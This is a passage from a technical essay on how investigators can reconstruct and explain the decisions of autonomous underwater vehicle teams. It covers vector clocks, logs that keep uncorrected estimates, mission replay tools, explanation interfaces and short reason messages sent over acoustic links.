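By the timestamps, C identified the fishing boat 20 s before B left its lane. The events' Lamport numbers, 3 and 4, give the same order. Someone reading either record might think B's software had ignored C's report. But B could not have taken the report into account. The report was C's second event, and the entry for C in B's vector was still zero when B left its lane, so no message from C had reached B, either directly or through A.

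This still holds if B's clock was 30 s slow. B would then have logged the turn at 14:10:30, before C's report, but it would also have logged A's first message as arriving 28 s before A sent it, which would expose the error.

A high number proves less than a low one. At 14:11:22, B's entry for C rises to 2, which shows that B has received a message sent after C's report, but investigators would have to read A's status report to learn whether it mentioned a fishing boat.

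Information can also travel outside the recorded messages. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another computer. The computers have no record of the call, so they may put the second request first. An underwater team's logs have the same gap if they omit the supervisor's orders and the gateway's traffic.

Vectors use a lot of airtime. For ten vehicles with two-byte counters, each vector would take 20 bytes of a 30-byte packet. Numbering every message and logging each number sent and received uses less airtime, and investigators can calculate the vectors afterwards. But if A had sunk after passing C's report to B, the link between C and B would be missing from the logs, whereas a vector inside A's message would have survived in B's log.

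### When a correction replaces the evidence

A complete log can still be misleading if the software has rewritten it. For example, when a late measurement arrives, a navigation filter like the one NATO's researchers used off Iceland replaces the estimates that the vehicle acted on.

Suppose a vehicle may ping only north of a certain line. At 14:20:00 its estimate puts it 40 m north of the line, and it pings. At 14:20:15 it receives a position fix for 14:19:55, and the recalculated estimate puts its 14:20:00 position 60 m south of the line. An investigator who found only the new estimate would conclude that the software had failed to apply the limit, when the cause was a navigation error. A correction in the other direction could hide a real fault by making a ping that the software should have blocked look permissible.

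The log should therefore record two times for every estimate, the moment it describes and the moment the vehicle calculated it, and never overwrite an entry. It doesn't have to store every recalculation, because the same software can reproduce them from the original estimates, the late measurement and its arrival time. Tesei and colleagues describe deletions from the filter's working memory, not from the vehicle's log, so the log may well have kept the original estimates.

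Even one vehicle can have several estimates of its current position. On the Iceland vehicles, the filter ran on one computer and sent its estimates to a second, which treated them as position fixes and combined them with its own navigation. The support ship ran another filter for each vehicle so that people could monitor the mission. An investigator needs the estimate that the steering computer was using to explain why a vehicle turned, and the ship's estimate to explain why nobody intervened.

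Fused tracks and joined maps need the same care:

- **Tracks.** A log that contains only "77% submarine" can't show that C's detection added nothing about the target's identity. It has to keep each contribution separately. If the tracker weighs several explanations and discards the weaker ones, it should save the leading alternatives at each decision.
- **Maps.** Each map needs a version number, and so does each report based on it, because later matches can move the objects. Otherwise nobody can tell why a vehicle went to 407 m when the final map shows mines at 400 m and 415 m.

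### Replaying a mission

Some of the tools for reconstructing a team's decisions already exist. MOOS-IvP is open-source control software for marine vehicles, and the Iceland vehicles used its underlying framework, MOOS. The steering program in MOOS-IvP runs several behaviours at once, such as following a route or avoiding a collision. Each behaviour scores the possible courses and speeds, and the program picks the option with the highest weighted total.

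*The alogview Tool for Analyzing Mission Log Files* (Benjamin, 2022) describes how to replay these choices. The tool synchronises one log per vehicle and lets the user jump to any moment. It displays each behaviour's scores and weight, along with the combined scores, and marks the chosen option with a pin. It also lists warnings, mode changes, and the program that produced each logged value. An investigator could see, for instance, that following a contact had outweighed staying in a lane, and by how much.

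This is close to a record of the options considered, but only for steering. If an auction gave the vehicle that contact, the tool can show the bids only if the auction software logged them. Benjamin also notes that the scores can use enough memory to slow the replay on large missions.

NATO's research centre carried out "exercise reconstruction" with a planning tool called MSTPA as part of its role at Proud Manta, a 2013 anti-submarine exercise off Sicily, according to Marine Technology News' *NATO Center Tests Wave Glider in ASW Exercise* (2013). The article doesn't say how the centre did this or whether the reconstruction covered the vehicles' own decisions.

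### Explaining it to an operator

An operator at sea needs an answer faster than a mission replay can provide one. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) presents a chat interface that answers questions about what a vehicle is doing. The team, from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and the company SeeByte, had an expert watch recorded missions and explain aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did, then turned the comments into a decision tree. When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up, the software compares the tree with the mission data received so far. It might reply that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence (40–80%). Later data may show which explanation is right.

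In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), the same team tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked with underwater-vehicle software, seven for each style. Everyone watched three recorded missions.

| Explanation | Self-rated gain in understanding (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 | 68% |

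Participants rated their own understanding higher when given several brief reasons, and this difference was statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not. The result is sensible, but the evidence is thin because nobody checked whether participants had understood correctly. The analysis also appears to treat each person's ratings of the three missions as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

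The bigger problem for an investigator is that the explanation comes from an expert's account of normal behaviour, not from the vehicle's own calculations. If a software fault made the vehicle spiral up, the interface could still show "getting a GPS fix" as the likely reason.

### Replay, explanation and responsibility

A replay feeds the recorded inputs into the same software and checks that it makes the same decision. For the trawler, a replay would confirm that the software calculated 77% and sent D and E out of their lanes, but it wouldn't show which input mattered.

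To explain the decision, an investigator can change one input and run the software again. Removing C's detection, for example, would leave the estimated chance of a submarine at 45%. If D and E then stayed in their lanes, C's detection was decisive. If they still left, something else caused them to leave, perhaps a low threshold for following contacts.

Neither result shows who was responsible. Someone set the factor of 4 for C's detection, someone tested it, and a commander approved the mission with that software. The evidence of those decisions is ashore, in design records, test reports and orders, so even perfect vehicle logs could leave open the question of command responsibility discussed earlier.

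Decisions made by learned policies, like those of the simulated vehicles trained to chase a target, are harder to explain. Engineers can replay a decision if they have the exact network, its inputs and any random numbers it used. If the network keeps learning at sea, they need a copy of it from the moment of the decision. But the decision comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, with no rule such as "multiply by 4" to inspect.

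One approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the policy, then explain the simpler model. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues use such models to show why a vehicle activates particular behaviours. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt thesis, reports that such models approximated a vehicle's autonomy satisfactorily. They could help operators with everyday questions, but they are less reliable for investigating an accident, because a model that matches 95% of the policy's decisions may fail on the unusual one under investigation. Changing the inputs and rerunning the original policy is slower but tests the software that made the decision.

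### A reason in 18 bytes

Operators get full logs only after recovering the vehicle, if at all. Until then, a vehicle could send a short reason with each important decision. Gliders already do something similar when they surface. In July 2025, one glider's report listed the code, time, and mission for its last abort, along with the detail "M_DEPTH not updating", which means its depth reading had stopped changing (Rutgers, 2025).

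The table shows what vehicle D might have sent at 14:14 in the trawler example.

| Content | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | 3 | 14:14:00 |
| Old and new task | 2 | Search northern lane, follow track 3 |
| Reason code | 1 | Better crossing angle |
| Track and chance of a submarine | 2 | Track 3, 77% |
| Main alternative and its chance | 2 | Fishing boat, 15% |
| Sources and type of evidence | 3 | A, B and C, faint sound only |
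| Versions of plan and limits | 2 | Plan 6, limits 2 |
| Number of the full log entry | 3 | 48,210 |

With a 4-byte authentication tag and two bytes for the sender and message counter, the message is 24 bytes long and takes about 2 s to send at 100 bits a second. If D's and E's messages had arrived with the track report at 15:00, the supervisor would have learned that two lanes had been empty for 46 minutes and that the identification was based on faint sounds.

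The codes can express only reasons that the designers thought of, and a vehicle with faulty software may send a false one. Teammates should still store every reason message they receive, because if D sinks, those 18 bytes may be the only remaining record of its part in the decision.
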